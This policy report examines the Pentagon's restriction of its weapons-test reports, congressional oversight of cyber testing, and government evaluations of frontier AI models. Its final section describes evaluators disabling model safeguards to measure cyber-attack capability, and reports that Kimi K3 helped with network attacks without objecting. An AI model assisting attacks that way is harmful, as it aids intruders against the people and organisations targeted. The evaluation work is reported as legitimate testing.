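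The amendment alone would not have forced the office to give up its controlled version, because the office had already published an uncontrolled version for fiscal 2021. Congress also set no minimum for what the uncontrolled version must contain. The office could apparently still repeat the 2021 arrangement.

### The F-35 before, during and after

The table compares the office's public articles on the F-35, using the House Democrats' letter and Breaking Defense's account of the later edition. A dash means that neither source gives the item, though the office may still have included it.

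| Subject | Before fiscal 2021 | Fiscal 2021, public edition | Fiscal 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability and availability | Figures published | Figures missing | — |
| Hardware and software faults | Described | Many details missing | Units were receiving "immature" software, and testers kept finding faults |
| Engine shortage | Effect on readiness described | Details missing | — |
| Tests of upgraded hardware | — | — | Poorly planned; some test instruments were not yet on contract |
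| Move to the new maintenance system, ODIN | — | — | Delayed to at least June 2024 after testers found severe faults |

The items that the letter lists as missing from the 2021 article mostly concern how often the plane breaks down and how many planes can fly. None of them would give an intruder a way into the aircraft's computers. The Pentagon could have made a military case for withholding current availability figures, since a fleet short of engines can fly fewer missions and an enemy planner would like to know that. But that case has little to do with hacking, and it would not justify removing every kind of performance data.

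The public edition for 2021 left out even more about the CH-53K, a Marine Corps helicopter. Earlier articles had described both the faults that testers found and the improvements since the previous year, but the 2021 edition contained no data on how the helicopter performed in tests. The Marine Corps therefore avoided public criticism but also lost public credit for its repairs.

The single report of January 2023 also included cyber findings, at the office's usual level of generality. It raised concerns about whether a hypersonic missile, the AGM-183A, could survive a cyberattack, and listed cyber survivability among the T-7A training aircraft's most important problems. The office also disclosed that the Pentagon was not doing realistic cyber tests on the commercial side of the cloud services it used. These findings give verdicts and identify gaps in testing without explaining how to carry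 out an attack.

### The removal of July 2026

On July 30, 2026, the office's director, Amy Henninger, restricted access to 25 years of unclassified annual reports. The department explained that foreign adversaries could use AI to combine "disparate, unclassified data points" into detailed profiles of American vulnerabilities, according to *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026), a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times. Readers now need a Common Access Card, an identity card the Pentagon issues to military personnel, government employees and contractors after an FBI background check. The department stressed that its defense partners could still get the reports.

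Officials had also taken the reports offline briefly after the September 11, 2001, attacks, but they continued to give printed copies to news organizations. The Straits Times mentions no similar arrangement for 2026. At her nomination hearing in 2025, Henninger had promised Warren that the office's reports would inform the public "to the maximum extent possible".

Dan Grazier, a longtime critic of Pentagon weapons buying, told Responsible Statecraft, an online foreign policy magazine, that the controlled edition under President Biden was "another tactic" to weaken the office. The Trump administration has since cut the office's authorized civilian staff from 126 to 30. The 2026 restriction was much broader than the earlier one. In 2022 the public still received a report with articles on the affected programs, while in 2026 the public lost website access to every edition, including reports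 on tests from the year 2000. Administrations of different parties made these decisions, so partisanship alone is a poor explanation.

The Project on Government Oversight (POGO) soon found that the office had removed the links but not the files. As late as August 17, anyone who knew a report's web address could still open it on the same Pentagon website, and others could find it through search engines. POGO copied the documents into its own archive, along with the lists of programs the office oversees.

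For at least 18 days, the restriction mainly stopped people who look for reports through a website's menu. It would hardly have affected a foreign intelligence service that collects documents automatically. The department had said it had moved the reports to a secure network, and perhaps it had neglected to delete the public copies. But if officials believed the files were dangerous enough to justify overriding 25 years of practice, they should have checked that the public copies were gone.

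On August 12 Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both members of the armed services committees, asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to restore the reports. In their letter (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026), they also asked what analysis led to the removal and set a deadline of August 26. Military Times mentioned no reply or restoration when it covered the dispute on August 31, and neither appears to have become public by late 2026. In an August copy of DOT&E's website, the menu no longer included the annual reports, but the *Legislation* page still listed the section of law that requires them.

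Earlier in 2026, defense officials had also blocked the public version of GAO's yearly report on the F-35 by labeling it CUI. According to The Straits Times, this was the first time that had happened in the more than 20 years GAO had issued these assessments. GAO could not overrule the label.

### What the two publication laws require

Congress added the requirement that the test office's annual reports be unclassified on October 13, 1994, and required them to be free of dissemination controls only with the 2022 amendment, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces § 139*. Both requirements are therefore more recent than Greg Williams of POGO suggested when he told Bloomberg that the 1983 law creating the office made them clear. The defense act for fiscal 2026 changed other parts of the section but not this clause, according to the notes reproduced by CounselStack.

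The clause covers only what Congress receives, so the office had presumably complied months before it took the 2025 edition down. The clause still puts the Pentagon in an awkward position, because readers should not need an identity card in July to see a report that required no dissemination controls in March.

The duty to inform the public comes from a different section, 10 U.S.C. § 122a. Since December 2013, it has required the Secretary of Defense to post on a public website, "to the maximum extent practicable", every report that the law requires the department to send to Congress. Before that, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), the department only had to supply such reports on request. The posting rule applies to reports submitted after December 26, 2013, so it covers only about the newer half of the editions that Henninger restricted.

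Williams called the wording "extraordinarily plain", and POGO concluded that the removal appears to violate federal law. Neither his quoted remarks nor POGO's article mentions the exceptions. The duty to post does not apply to a report that contains any of the following:

- classified information
- proprietary information
- information exempt from release under the Freedom of Information Act
- any other type of information that the Secretary decides should stay private in the interest of national security

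The last exception gives the Secretary wide discretion. He could argue that the reports have become a national security risk now that AI can search them together. Congress also didn't specify how long a report must stay online, so he could claim that the department met the requirement when it first posted each one.

But the exception depends on a determination by the Secretary. In its statement, as reported, the department attributed the decision to Henninger and mentioned no determination by Hegseth. If he made none, the department seems to have broken the law at least for the newer editions, unless another exception applies. An exception under the Freedom of Information Act is unlikely to apply, since the office had cleared all these reports for release. The Pentagon also asked Congress in June for an additional exemption, which suggests it doubted whether the existing ones were enough.

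Another provision of section 122a could help outsiders notice future gaps. Twice a year the Secretary must publish a list of the reports the law required the department to send to Congress in the previous six months, with the title, date and legal basis of each. The provision makes no exception for withheld reports, so the list should show that an annual test report exists even when nobody outside the government can read it, much as GAO's list does for restricted audits.

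### Why the two episodes can't settle the question about attackers

In principle, someone could use the 2021 edition to measure whether publication leads to attacks. At least 22 programs lost public detail, other programs kept theirs, and a year later the office reversed the change. If the published details had helped attackers, attempts to break into those programs might have fallen relative to the others in 2022 and risen again in 2023.

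Even with secret data on intrusions, the comparison would be weak. The services may have restricted the programs they already knew to be under attack. The older editions stayed online, so an adversary lost only one year of new information. Much of the missing detail concerned reliability, which matters little to a hacker. Intrusions into weapons programs are also probably too few, and defenders discover them too late, for a one-year difference to mean much. The 2026 removal is an even weaker test, because the files remained available for weeks and POGO then published copies.

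In their reported statements in 2022 and 2026, officials did not mention any intrusion in which an attacker had used a test report. Guertin's published explanation for returning to one report concerns Congress and the law, not any effect on attacks. This doesn't prove that the reports were harmless, since foreign intelligence services don't reveal what they read and the Pentagon may have evidence it cannot publish. But the Pentagon could probably have said in general terms that such evidence existed, and it mentioned only what adversaries could do.

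Even clear evidence that publishing ordinary software flaws increases attacks would not show that publishing verdicts on weapons does. A newly published flaw in a common program is useful to attackers because thousands of organizations run the program on machines that anyone can reach over the Internet, and some organizations are slow to fix the flaw. A statement that a fighter aircraft needs more cyber testing identifies no flaw, and an outsider cannot simply connect to the aircraft.

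The Pentagon could test its claim more directly by giving two equally skilled red teams the same AI tools and asking each to use public sources to describe the likely weaknesses of several weapons. Only one team could use the annual reports. The test office holds the classified results, so it could check which team's descriptions were more accurate. If the reports made a large difference, the office could identify which passages helped and keep similar ones out of later editions. It could publish the overall result without naming the weapons.

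### What an adversary could compile

The Pentagon's argument has some merit. An adversary who saw the office repeat its recommendation about ALIS, the F-35's old maintenance system, year after year could reasonably conclude that the system is worth examining. But the adversary would still not know what the flaws are or how to reach them, and a capable adversary would probably examine a system that manages maintenance for hundreds of fighters anyway.

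The danger grows when someone combines the reports with other sources, as a news article did in November 2026. The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs many of the Pentagon's networks, had invited companies to propose a replacement for part of the system that checks who may log in to what. Biometric Update's *Pentagon seeks new identity system after years of modernization* combined that invitation with the test office's finding that the agency had not funded operational tests of the system in fiscal 2025.

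The combination is more revealing than either source alone because it shows that the system had known weaknesses and that the designated testers had no money to test it. However, the technical details came from the invitation, which named outdated software and described gaps in how the system detects conflicting access rights. The Pentagon issued the invitation on November 6, more than three months after removing the test reports to prevent this kind of compilation. The test office revealed only the lack of funding, which is useful mainly for asking the agency why it didn't pay for the tests.

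If compilation is the main danger, the department would get more protection from reviewing the technical detail in its contract documents than from restricting its test reports. That review would be a large job, and companies need a description of the work to bid on it. But the department could give the more sensitive parts only to bidders it has checked, while no comparable private audience could replace the public as readers of the test reports.

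AI can shorten the work of reading every edition closely and comparing each program across the years, which would take a person months. A major foreign intelligence service could always afford the staff to do this, and has probably kept its own copies since 2000. The time saved matters more to smaller groups, but few of them could reach a weapon's computers even with a good list of its problems. The Pentagon has a stronger case where AI continually matches new reports with new contracts, budgets and job advertisements, because doing that by hand would be expensive even for a rich government.

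The same AI tools would help people who oversee the Pentagon. A congressional aide or a reporter could use them to find every cyber recommendation that a program has ignored for three years, which few offices have the staff to do by hand. With the reports behind a login, the public can no longer search them this way, but any adversary who saved the files still can.

### Anonymous results and re-identification

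AI could also be used to work out which organization an anonymous result describes. The test office's program articles carry little of this risk because they already name the system. The risk is greater for its findings on military commands, GAO's 2018 report on weapons, and CISA's accounts of single break-ins.

Someone trying to identify an unnamed organization would start with a list of candidates and rule out those that don't fit the published facts. The risk therefore depends on how many candidates there are and how many unusual facts are published about the same case. CISA's advisories give many such facts about a single organization, while GAO scattered its findings across separate incidents, so AI threatens anonymity more in the advisories than in GAO's report. Yet the advisories remained public, while the Pentagon withdrew reports that name their subjects.

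A match is also hard to confirm from outside. An AI system might name a plausible but wrong organization, which could hardly clear itself without discussing its own security. CISA could reduce both risks by asking analysts who don't know which organization was tested to identify it from a draft, using the best AI tools available, and then removing the details that helped them. The agency may already do something similar, but it doesn't mention this in its advisories.

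### Old reports, new reports and reports that never appear

By July 2026, the 16 editions for fiscal 2000 to 2015 were all more than ten years old, which is the default limit for keeping even classified information secret. Many of the systems in them have changed greatly or left service. Weapons can stay in use for decades, though, and some of their flaws remain. Officials could have removed only the few passages that describe a weakness that is still open and left the rest online.

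Newer editions deserve more care, though mostly in sentences that identify specific flaws. When the office reports that a system is not survivable, Congress learns that the money has not yet bought a system that works under attack, and an attacker learns very little he can act on. He could do much more with the name of a faulty component. The office already leaves most such details to its classified reports, and reviewers check each public draft. A department worried about AI could have told those reviewers to compare drafts with earlier editions and other public documents.

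Withdrawing the annual reports could not keep them from anyone who had already saved copies, and the same was true of the missile defense report in 2006. No public copy of GAO's F-35 report for 2026 seems to exist, so that restriction may keep information from an adversary. It also leaves readers with nothing from 2026 to compare with earlier years.

The same will be true of the test office's next edition, due on January 31, 2027, if the office publishes it only behind the login. Hegseth will have to post the edition publicly unless one of the exceptions applies.

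## What Congress learns and what it does with it

The Pentagon restricted public access to its test office's reports in July 2026, but Congress still receives them by law. The fuller versions go mainly to a few committees, so most legislators depend largely on what the public can read.

### Who may read what

| Channel | Example | Who can read or hear it | What they may repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
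| Public report | The test office's annual report | Every member and aide | Everything |
| CUI version | The fuller annual report for fiscal 2021 | Committees and their staff; other offices have met refusals | Little in public, though the CUI rules bind executive agencies directly and others mainly by agreement |
| Classified report or annex | The report on the F/A-18's infrared pod | Members, mostly through the committee that receives it; aides with a clearance and a need to know | Nothing to people without access, except what the agency clears |
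| Closed briefing | The classified briefing GAO promised on its 2018 weapons audit | Those whom the committee and the briefers admit | Depends on the material discussed |

Members of Congress are entitled by their office to handle classified information without a security clearance, but their aides need one. A member can rarely study a long technical report herself, so in practice her access depends on whether she has a cleared aide who is allowed to see it.

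The Constitution protects members of Congress from prosecution for what they say in legislative proceedings. A senator could therefore read a secret finding on the Senate floor without going to prison, but the Senate could discipline her, and the Pentagon would probably be more careful about what it told her afterward. An aide who gave the same finding to a reporter could lose his clearance and face charges.

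The CUI rules are supposed to be looser, but in a U.S. Senate letter (2023) to Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin, Mazie Hirono and four other Democratic senators complained that the Pentagon was applying them more strictly to some legislators than to others. They wrote that the department and the military services often refused to give CUI to individual members because they considered it equivalent to giving it to the public. Officials sometimes gave the material to committee staff but not to the staff in members' own offices. All five senators sat on the Armed Services Committee, so even a seat there didn't guarantee that a senator's own aides could read what the committee had received.

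The senators had a good legal argument. Under the executive order that created the CUI system, a CUI label has no bearing on disclosures to the legislative branch. Officials had also cited exemptions under the Freedom of Information Act, but that law does not authorize withholding information from Congress. The senators added that the department often left off the markings that show who controlled a document and why, so an office whose request was refused couldn't tell whom to challenge.

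One court ruling the senators cited is less helpful to them, because it has agencies distinguish between requests members make in their official capacity and those they make as individuals. The Pentagon could try to treat a request from a single office as an individual one. The letter also relies on the experience of the senators and their colleagues, and it doesn't identify any document the Pentagon refused to hand over. It is good evidence that the practice existed, but it doesn't show how common refusals were or whether any involved red-team results.

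### Patrols and alarms

A 1984 theory by the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz helps explain why public reports matter to legislators who could ask for secret ones. They distinguished "police patrol" oversight, in which legislators inspect a sample of what agencies do for problems, from "fire alarm" oversight, in which legislators wait for citizens, interest groups or the press to complain and then respond. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators generally prefer fire alarms, because other people do the searching and the legislators get credit for solving a problem that somebody cares about.

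A committee can oversee secret testing by ordering an audit or reading a classified report, but outsiders can't raise an alarm about a result they aren't allowed to see, unless someone leaks it. People who live beside a polluted river can complain without reading a government report, but a soldier whose radio an enemy could disable would probably not find out before a war. Published test results are therefore one of the few ways outsiders can learn about problems in weapons and military networks and raise an alarm.

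The test office combines patrol and alarm oversight. Congress created it as a permanent monitor and receives its reports directly, but publication also lets outsiders use the findings to raise alarms. So when Congress acts after a critical report, it is hard to tell whether it is responding to the report itself or to the public reaction.

### The Joint Regional Security Stacks

The Joint Regional Security Stacks (JRSS) are room-sized sets of commercial equipment that filter network traffic and look for intruders for many military bases at once. The Pentagon began building them in 2013 to replace defenses that bases mostly ran themselves. It planned to use them on its main unclassified network and its Secret network.

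Congress intervened before the test office had published a separate article on the system. The defense act for fiscal 2017, signed in December 2016, barred the department from declaring any of the stacks fully operational before a formal operational test, Federal News Network reported. Pentagon leaders could avoid the test if they certified that the system was vital to national security and showed Congress other evidence that it worked. The test office had sent the military services three memos that August and September recommending operational testing, according to its article *Joint Information Environment (JIE)*. Legislators may have known about the memos, but GAO had also criticized the wider project that July. The intervention looks more like routine oversight than a response to a public warning.

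The test office published the first public findings in January 2018 in *Joint Regional Security Stack (JRSS)*, its article for fiscal 2017. It reported that the stacks, as the Air Force used them, could not help defenders protect the network against realistic attacks. The equipment was complicated to combine, and the operators lacked training and settled procedures. One group had enough staff for four stacks but was managing nine. The office recommended that the Pentagon stop deploying the system until it could show that it worked, and said a classified report would follow.

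The office's published recommendation was only to stop adding stacks until tests went better, but press reports made it sound stronger. When the office repeated the advice a year later, Defense One's *Is it time to rethink JRSS?* (2019) said that the program needed to be shut down, at least for now. C4ISRNET's *The Pentagon has a decision to make* (2020) later said that the office had suggested scrapping the program. A legislator who relied on this coverage would have known which system had problems but would have thought the testers' verdict was harsher than it was.

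For two years the public criticism had little visible effect on the unclassified network. By the end of fiscal 2019, 13 of the 20 planned stacks were operating there, and the test office reported that the decision to move more users behind them did not depend on test results. The Pentagon treated the system as a "technology refresh" rather than a formal acquisition program, so the law that bars full production of major weapons until Congress has a test report presumably didn't apply. The department did order a strategic review in 2018, which the office attributed to problems testers had found in the field.

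A red-team test in February 2020 had a more direct effect. The team and specialists from the test office examined four stacks on the Secret network that were not yet carrying traffic. The test office wrote that the poor results contributed to the program office's decision to shut the stacks down and to a delay in further deployment until fiscal 2023. This effect is documented, but it came through the department, which acted on the results before the test office published them.

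Congress increased the pressure in June 2020, when the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed that the Pentagon either turn the Joint Regional Security Stacks (JRSS) into a formal program or replace them within five years, according to FCW's *Senate NDAA repeals protest pilot, seeks clarity on JRSS* (2020). The committee said that using the stacks on the Secret network was inappropriate because they had "limited cybersecurity capability" and alternatives existed. The compromise bill negotiated with the House barred spending on the Secret version, ordered an outside review of the whole system and set a deadline of October 1, 2021, for a decision.

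In July 2021 the Pentagon's chief information officer decided to abandon the Secret version of the Joint Regional Security Stack and phase out the other version within five years. The test office's fiscal 2021 article, *Joint Regional Security Stack (JRSS)*, described this decision as "pursuant to" the defense act. *DISA announces contract award for Thunderdome Prototype* (McConnell, 2022), an article from the agency that ran the stacks, attributed the phase-out to "both independent and baseline reviews", apparently the ones Congress had demanded.

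The link between the law and the decision to end the program is therefore well documented, but the link between the test reports and the law is an inference. The committee's reason closely matches the testers' verdict, but the passage that C4ISRNET quoted doesn't cite a test report. GAO and the Pentagon's inspector general (DoD OIG) had also raised doubts, and DoD OIG had found that the program's managers had not followed their own plan for handling vulnerabilities. Committee members could probably also read the classified results, but publication clearly allowed them to write in an open bill report that the system was weak, because the test office had already said so in public.

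Officials defended the system, saying that it reduced the number of places where attackers could enter, that it let defenders see much more of the network, and that they had dealt with the testers' concerns. After the decision, Stephen Wallace of the Defense Information Systems Agency still credited the stacks with standardizing defenses across the department, according to C4ISRNET's *The Pentagon is moving away from the Joint Regional Security Stacks* (2021). David Mihelcic, the agency's former chief technology officer, called the ban on the Secret version a mistake, because an intruder who got into that network would meet fewer defenses than on the unclassified one. He wanted Congress to direct the money toward newer security tools. The testers could establish that the stacks didn't work well, but not whether using them was better than waiting for a replacement.

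The phase-out has been slow. According to a budget summary in HigherGov's *Joint Regional Security Stacks (JRSS)*, nine stacks were expected to remain at the end of fiscal 2025 and the last to close by fiscal 2027, about nine years after the test office first advised the Pentagon to stop deploying them.

### Legislation on weapons and the 2018 GAO report

GAO's 2018 report on weapons, which named none of them, is harder to connect to a particular law. Congress had already passed two laws on the cybersecurity of weapons before GAO published the report, so it cannot have caused either. The defense act for fiscal 2016 required the evaluation of weapons for cyber vulnerabilities. Section 1640 of the defense act for fiscal 2018 became law in December 2017, ten months before the report came out, and in fiscal 2019 the test office was helping to assess the cybersecurity of major weapons under it.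 GAO did the work for the Senate Armed Services Committee, so the report was itself part of Congress's own search for problems.

GAO followed up in March 2021 and found that contracts for some weapons left out cybersecurity requirements. It recommended that the Army, Navy and Marine Corps give their programs guidance on writing them. The defense act for fiscal 2021 revised the rules on weapons assessments. The act came after GAO's 2018 report, but several other bodies had also been urging Congress to do more about military cybersecurity, so the timing is weak evidence that GAO's findings led to the change.

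Whether a report named the system may have affected how Congress responded. Because the test office named JRSS, legislators could write a provision about that system and cut off money for part of it. GAO's findings, which did not name programs, supported rules for weapons in general, such as regular assessments and better contracts. Such rules may do more good in the long run because they also cover programs that nobody has tested yet, but they put no particular pressure on the program that had fixed only one of 20 flaws. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, and the systems also differed in cost and in how easily the Pentagon could replace them.

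### Acting on findings the public can't see

Congress can exercise some oversight using reports that the public cannot read. In June 2018, a House subcommittee held a closed hearing on GAO's audit of the CDC. By August, the CDC had carried out more than half of the technical recommendations, four months before the public could read any version of the audit.

The case has limits as evidence. The report was restricted but not classified, and the subcommittee announced its hearing publicly. The CDC also knew that GAO would come back to check its repairs, so it might have made the same progress without the hearing. The committee had requested the audit, which gave it a reason to follow up that it wouldn't have with an unrequested report. The committee chairman's public description of Finding 38 also shows that a committee can say more than the auditors do.

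A case that rests on classified findings alone is harder to document. Congress can put funding instructions in a classified annex to a bill, so a successful intervention might never become public. In December 2018, for example, the test office completed a report that the Senate Appropriations Committee had ordered on preventing and recovering from cyber intrusions. The office mentioned the report in a passage about its classified work but did not say what the senators did with it.

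Secret findings do have effects inside the Pentagon. In fiscal 2019 the test office took part in classified assessments of the systems that carry orders to nuclear forces. It wrote that officials briefed the results to the department's highest leaders, who then paid much more attention to the problem. The office was describing the influence of its own work, so its claim deserves some caution, but the claim is consistent with the shutdown of the Secret stacks in 2020. Secret reports can be enough when the people who read them have the authority and the will to act, and publication matters more when those people would prefer not to use their authority.

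### The 2025 cuts to the test office

Congress can learn only about systems that somebody has tested, and testers of JRSS repeatedly ran short of red teams. The Pentagon postponed the main operational test of JRSS in 2017 partly because no red team was available, and in early 2019 testers reduced an assessment to a rehearsal for the same reason. In 2021 the test office again listed a shortage of red teams among the reasons no one had yet carried out a full simulated attack on JRSS. The test office had also reported in 2019 that several certified military red teams had lost so much skill that it could no longer use them effectively.

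On May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its civilian staff to 30 and end its contractor support within a week. He said an internal review had found redundant, nonessential work that the law didn't require and that slowed weapons deliveries to troops. The department expected to save more than $300 million a year. The military services have their own test teams, according to Air Force Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon's testing office in half, appoints new leader*, so the cuts did not end testing.

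Hegseth later gave a broader reason, saying in November 2025 that the Pentagon meant "to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk", according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). This is a serious argument, because a weapon that arrives three years late leaves troops with older equipment that may have worse flaws. It is weaker for cyber defects, because a commander cannot judge the risk of a flaw that nobody has found.

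The savings are also hard to check. Senator Warren and Representative Norcross wrote in their August 2026 letter that the Pentagon had provided no analysis to justify the reorganization. Congress had ordered a report on how the changes affected testing, due within 60 days of the fiscal 2026 appropriations act. The department still hadn't submitted it in May.

GAO reviewed the cuts at the request of the Senate Armed Services Committee and published the results on June 30, 2026. It found that authorized civilian posts had fallen from 126 to 30 and that the changes had reduced the office's capacity to oversee tests. The remaining staff told GAO that they had more programs than before, some in fields they didn't know well. They lost access to a central store of test data for about two months because the contract for it had stopped. They also had fewer secure rooms for classified work. They warned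 that weapons could reach troops with "undocumented operational shortfalls".

These warnings come from people who stood to lose jobs and colleagues, and GAO didn't confirm a case in which a flawed weapon had reached troops because of the cuts. GAO also acknowledged that the changes had streamlined some of the office's work. But a missed flaw might not be discovered for years, so the absence of a confirmed case after one year is weak evidence that the cuts were safe.

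Published staff figures differ mainly because they count different things. The office was authorized to fill 126 posts, and Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* reported that 106 of them were filled. Air Force Times counted 82 civilians and 12 military members before the order. The table in the text version of GAO's review adds up to only 89 posts for May 2025, without an explanation. GAO's figures for the period after the order all agree, at 30 posts in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026.

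The cyber staff recovered better than most. GAO listed ten civilian posts in the office's cyber assessment program before the cuts, five immediately afterward and nine by January 2026. The cuts may therefore have hurt red-team work on military commands less than the headline figure suggests, though the table doesn't show whether experienced people filled the restored posts or how much contractor help the staff had.

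The counts of weapons programs that the office stopped overseeing are more confusing. POGO gave the largest number in its *Fact Sheet*.

| Source | Before | After | Dropped | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAO | 265 | 173 | 92 | All programs on the oversight list, fiscal 2024 and 2025 |
| Letter of August 2026 | 265 | 173 | 92 | Same, citing GAO |
| POGO | 251 | 152 | 99 | Programs whose operational testing the office oversees |
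| Breaking Defense | 173 | 83, by subtraction | 90 | Takes 173 as the number before the cuts |

GAO and POGO are probably both right. The office also oversees live-fire tests, in which testers shoot at a system to see how it holds up, so a program can lose oversight of its operational tests but stay on the list for live-fire tests. If so, 14 programs were on the list only for other reasons before the change and 21 afterward, which would account for the difference of seven between the two totals. Breaking Defense seems to have taken GAO's end-of-period figure as the starting point. GAO's table shows a total of 173 for fiscal 2025 and between 237 and 266 for each of the four previous years.

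Not all of the 92 programs left the oversight list because of the staff cuts. GAO found that some had finished testing, been canceled or merged, and that the office had decided others no longer needed oversight. GAO didn't publish how many programs fell under each reason, so it's unclear how much the staff cuts shortened the list. POGO reported that the office cut its list of operational tests on the day of Amy Henninger's confirmation hearing, before she took over as director. At the hearing, she declined to promise to keep honoring requests from Congress to oversee particular programs. The Army's new rifle was one of the programs that lost oversight of their operational testing.

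The office also oversees little of the fastest-growing part of weapons buying. The Pentagon uses a shortcut called the middle tier of acquisition to get new equipment to troops quickly, and in February 2026 the office oversaw only 15 of about 110 such efforts. Congress had given it $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of them. Its staff told GAO that the services could use the shortcut to avoid the tests the law requires. GAO made no formal recommendations but suggested that Congress consider whether to explicitly require oversight of these programs.

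When a program leaves the list, the public no longer gets an article about it, and Congress may also lose the independent classified report that would have given its committees the details. The service buying the weapon then becomes the main source of information about its flaws. A legislator can contest a CUI label or request a secret annex, but neither helps if nobody outside the program has examined the system.

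GAO's review offers the clearest link between publication and a reaction in Congress. Six weeks after it appeared, Warren and Norcross cited it page by page, along with the Military Times article about it. They asked 26 questions, including which studies supported the cuts and whether military services or defense companies had helped choose the programs to drop. Before the review appeared, Congress had required the Secretary, in the fiscal 2026 defense act, to request enough money for the office to do its legal duties, and staffing had partly recovered to 45 posts, so the review caused neither.

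## What is published so far about security tests of AI developers

Congress requires the Pentagon test office to report on its programs every year. No comparable law covers government tests of frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Governments test these companies' products mostly under voluntary agreements, and nearly everything they have published is about the models rather than whether the companies can keep intruders out.

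### Testing a model and testing its developer

In a model test, testers examine what an AI model can do, or what users can make it do. They might ask it to write an attack on a web browser, or try to talk it out of refusing. In a developer test, they would examine whether the company can protect its networks and model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the company's permission. A red team would test a developer much as CISA's teams test a utility. It would send phishing emails to employees and then try to reach the servers that hold the weights.

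News reports make it easy to confuse tests of an AI developer's models with tests of its defenses. In May 2026, Rozen of Reuters described an American government agreement with Google, xAI and Microsoft to test their models for "security vulnerabilities". Government scientists were going to examine models that the companies handed over, but a reader could think the government would test the companies' defenses.

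No public record up to December 2026 shows that a government red team has tested a frontier AI developer's own security. Such a test may have taken place without being made public. CISA doesn't name the private organizations it tests, and two of its advisories didn't give the sector, so an AI developer could be among them. The American agreements of May 2026 also allow tests in classified environments. A legislator therefore can't find out from published documents whether anyone in government has tried, with a developer's permission, to steal its model weights.

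The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that in July 2026 the British and American testing institutes switched off the system-level safeguards on several American models to measure their maximum capabilities. A thief who ran stolen weights on his own machines would also be free of those safeguards. The test therefore gives a rough idea of what the thief would gain, but not of how hard the theft would be.

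### The American evaluations

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), does most of the American government's public work on model testing. The Biden administration set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, but has published reports on only a few.

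CAISI's recent reports mostly concern Chinese models, which it names. NIST evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot AI released in November 2025, and called it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, but placed it behind the leading American ones. In 2024, under its earlier name, the center and its British counterpart also published joint tests of two named American models, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. CAISI can therefore publish results on American companies when both it and the companies are willing.

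Naming the tested models makes the results easier to dispute. In May 2026 CAISI judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the leading American models and closest to OpenAI's older GPT-5, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. DeepSeek had presented it as roughly equal to the newer Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. CAISI also claimed that the gap between the US and China was widening, while an index from the private firm Artificial Analysis showed it holding fairly steady. Outsiders can't repeat CAISI's private tests, but they can compare its findings with other measurements of the same models, which they couldn't do for the unnamed weapons in GAO's 2018 report.

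CAISI was less open about American models in its next comparison, a joint assessment with the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published on July 23, 2026. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) measured how far each model got in turning 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser into working attacks. Kimi K3, another Moonshot model, scored 32.2 percent, and the leading American models averaged 76.2 percent. The American models gained full control of the target in 20 of the 41 tasks, and Kimi K3 in none.

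Shen (2026) pointed out in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the assessment doesn't name those American models. The institutes may have left the names out because they would have told readers whose model would be most dangerous without its safeguards. Readers also can't tell whether one company's model did much better than the others. NIST cautioned that the estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber capability rests on this single benchmark, so the margin of error is wider than for the other models.

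In a second test, on a simulated company network with about 20 machines, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. It also helped with attacks without objecting. Criminals can use these results, because anyone can download Kimi K3's weights and Moonshot can't take them back. But companies need the results too, to decide how quickly to fix their software, and criminals could easily have tried the model themselves.

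### The removed page and the halt to publication

On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow it to evaluate their models before and after release. Developers frequently give CAISI versions with reduced or removed safeguards, and experts from other agencies may take part in the evaluations. OpenAI and Anthropic had worked with CAISI since 2024 and renegotiated their terms, so all five companies were now in the voluntary scheme, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The announcement describes tests of models and joint research but doesn't mention any test of the companies' own networks.

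By the afternoon of May 11, the page had disappeared from the Commerce Department's website. The link first led to an error message and later to CAISI's own site. Reuters could not establish why, and neither the department nor the White House immediately responded. In June, unnamed people told the Wall Street Journal that White House officials had ordered the removal while they completed an executive order on AI (*White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, republished in Hindustan Times). The announcement's text is still public because a press-release service had carried it. The Pentagon's test reports also remained largely available elsewhere after their removal two months later.

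The same people said that officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the government carried out the order. The center continued to test models internally. Some officials thought Cairncross was using the halt to try to gain more control over testing. OpenAI wanted the center to have more resources and responsibility. The White House did not confirm the halt in its published reply and stressed that the whole administration was working together.

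The halt was not complete, since the Kimi K3 assessment appeared in July. It may have exempted Chinese models or joint work with Britain, but no published explanation confirms either. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports that by November the center had stopped publishing its research and Congress had asked why. The center had also been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). On November 24 it asked for public comment on a draft about test methods, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), in which "SI" is the administration's term for AI. The draft is useful to other testers but doesn't give Congress any particular model's results.

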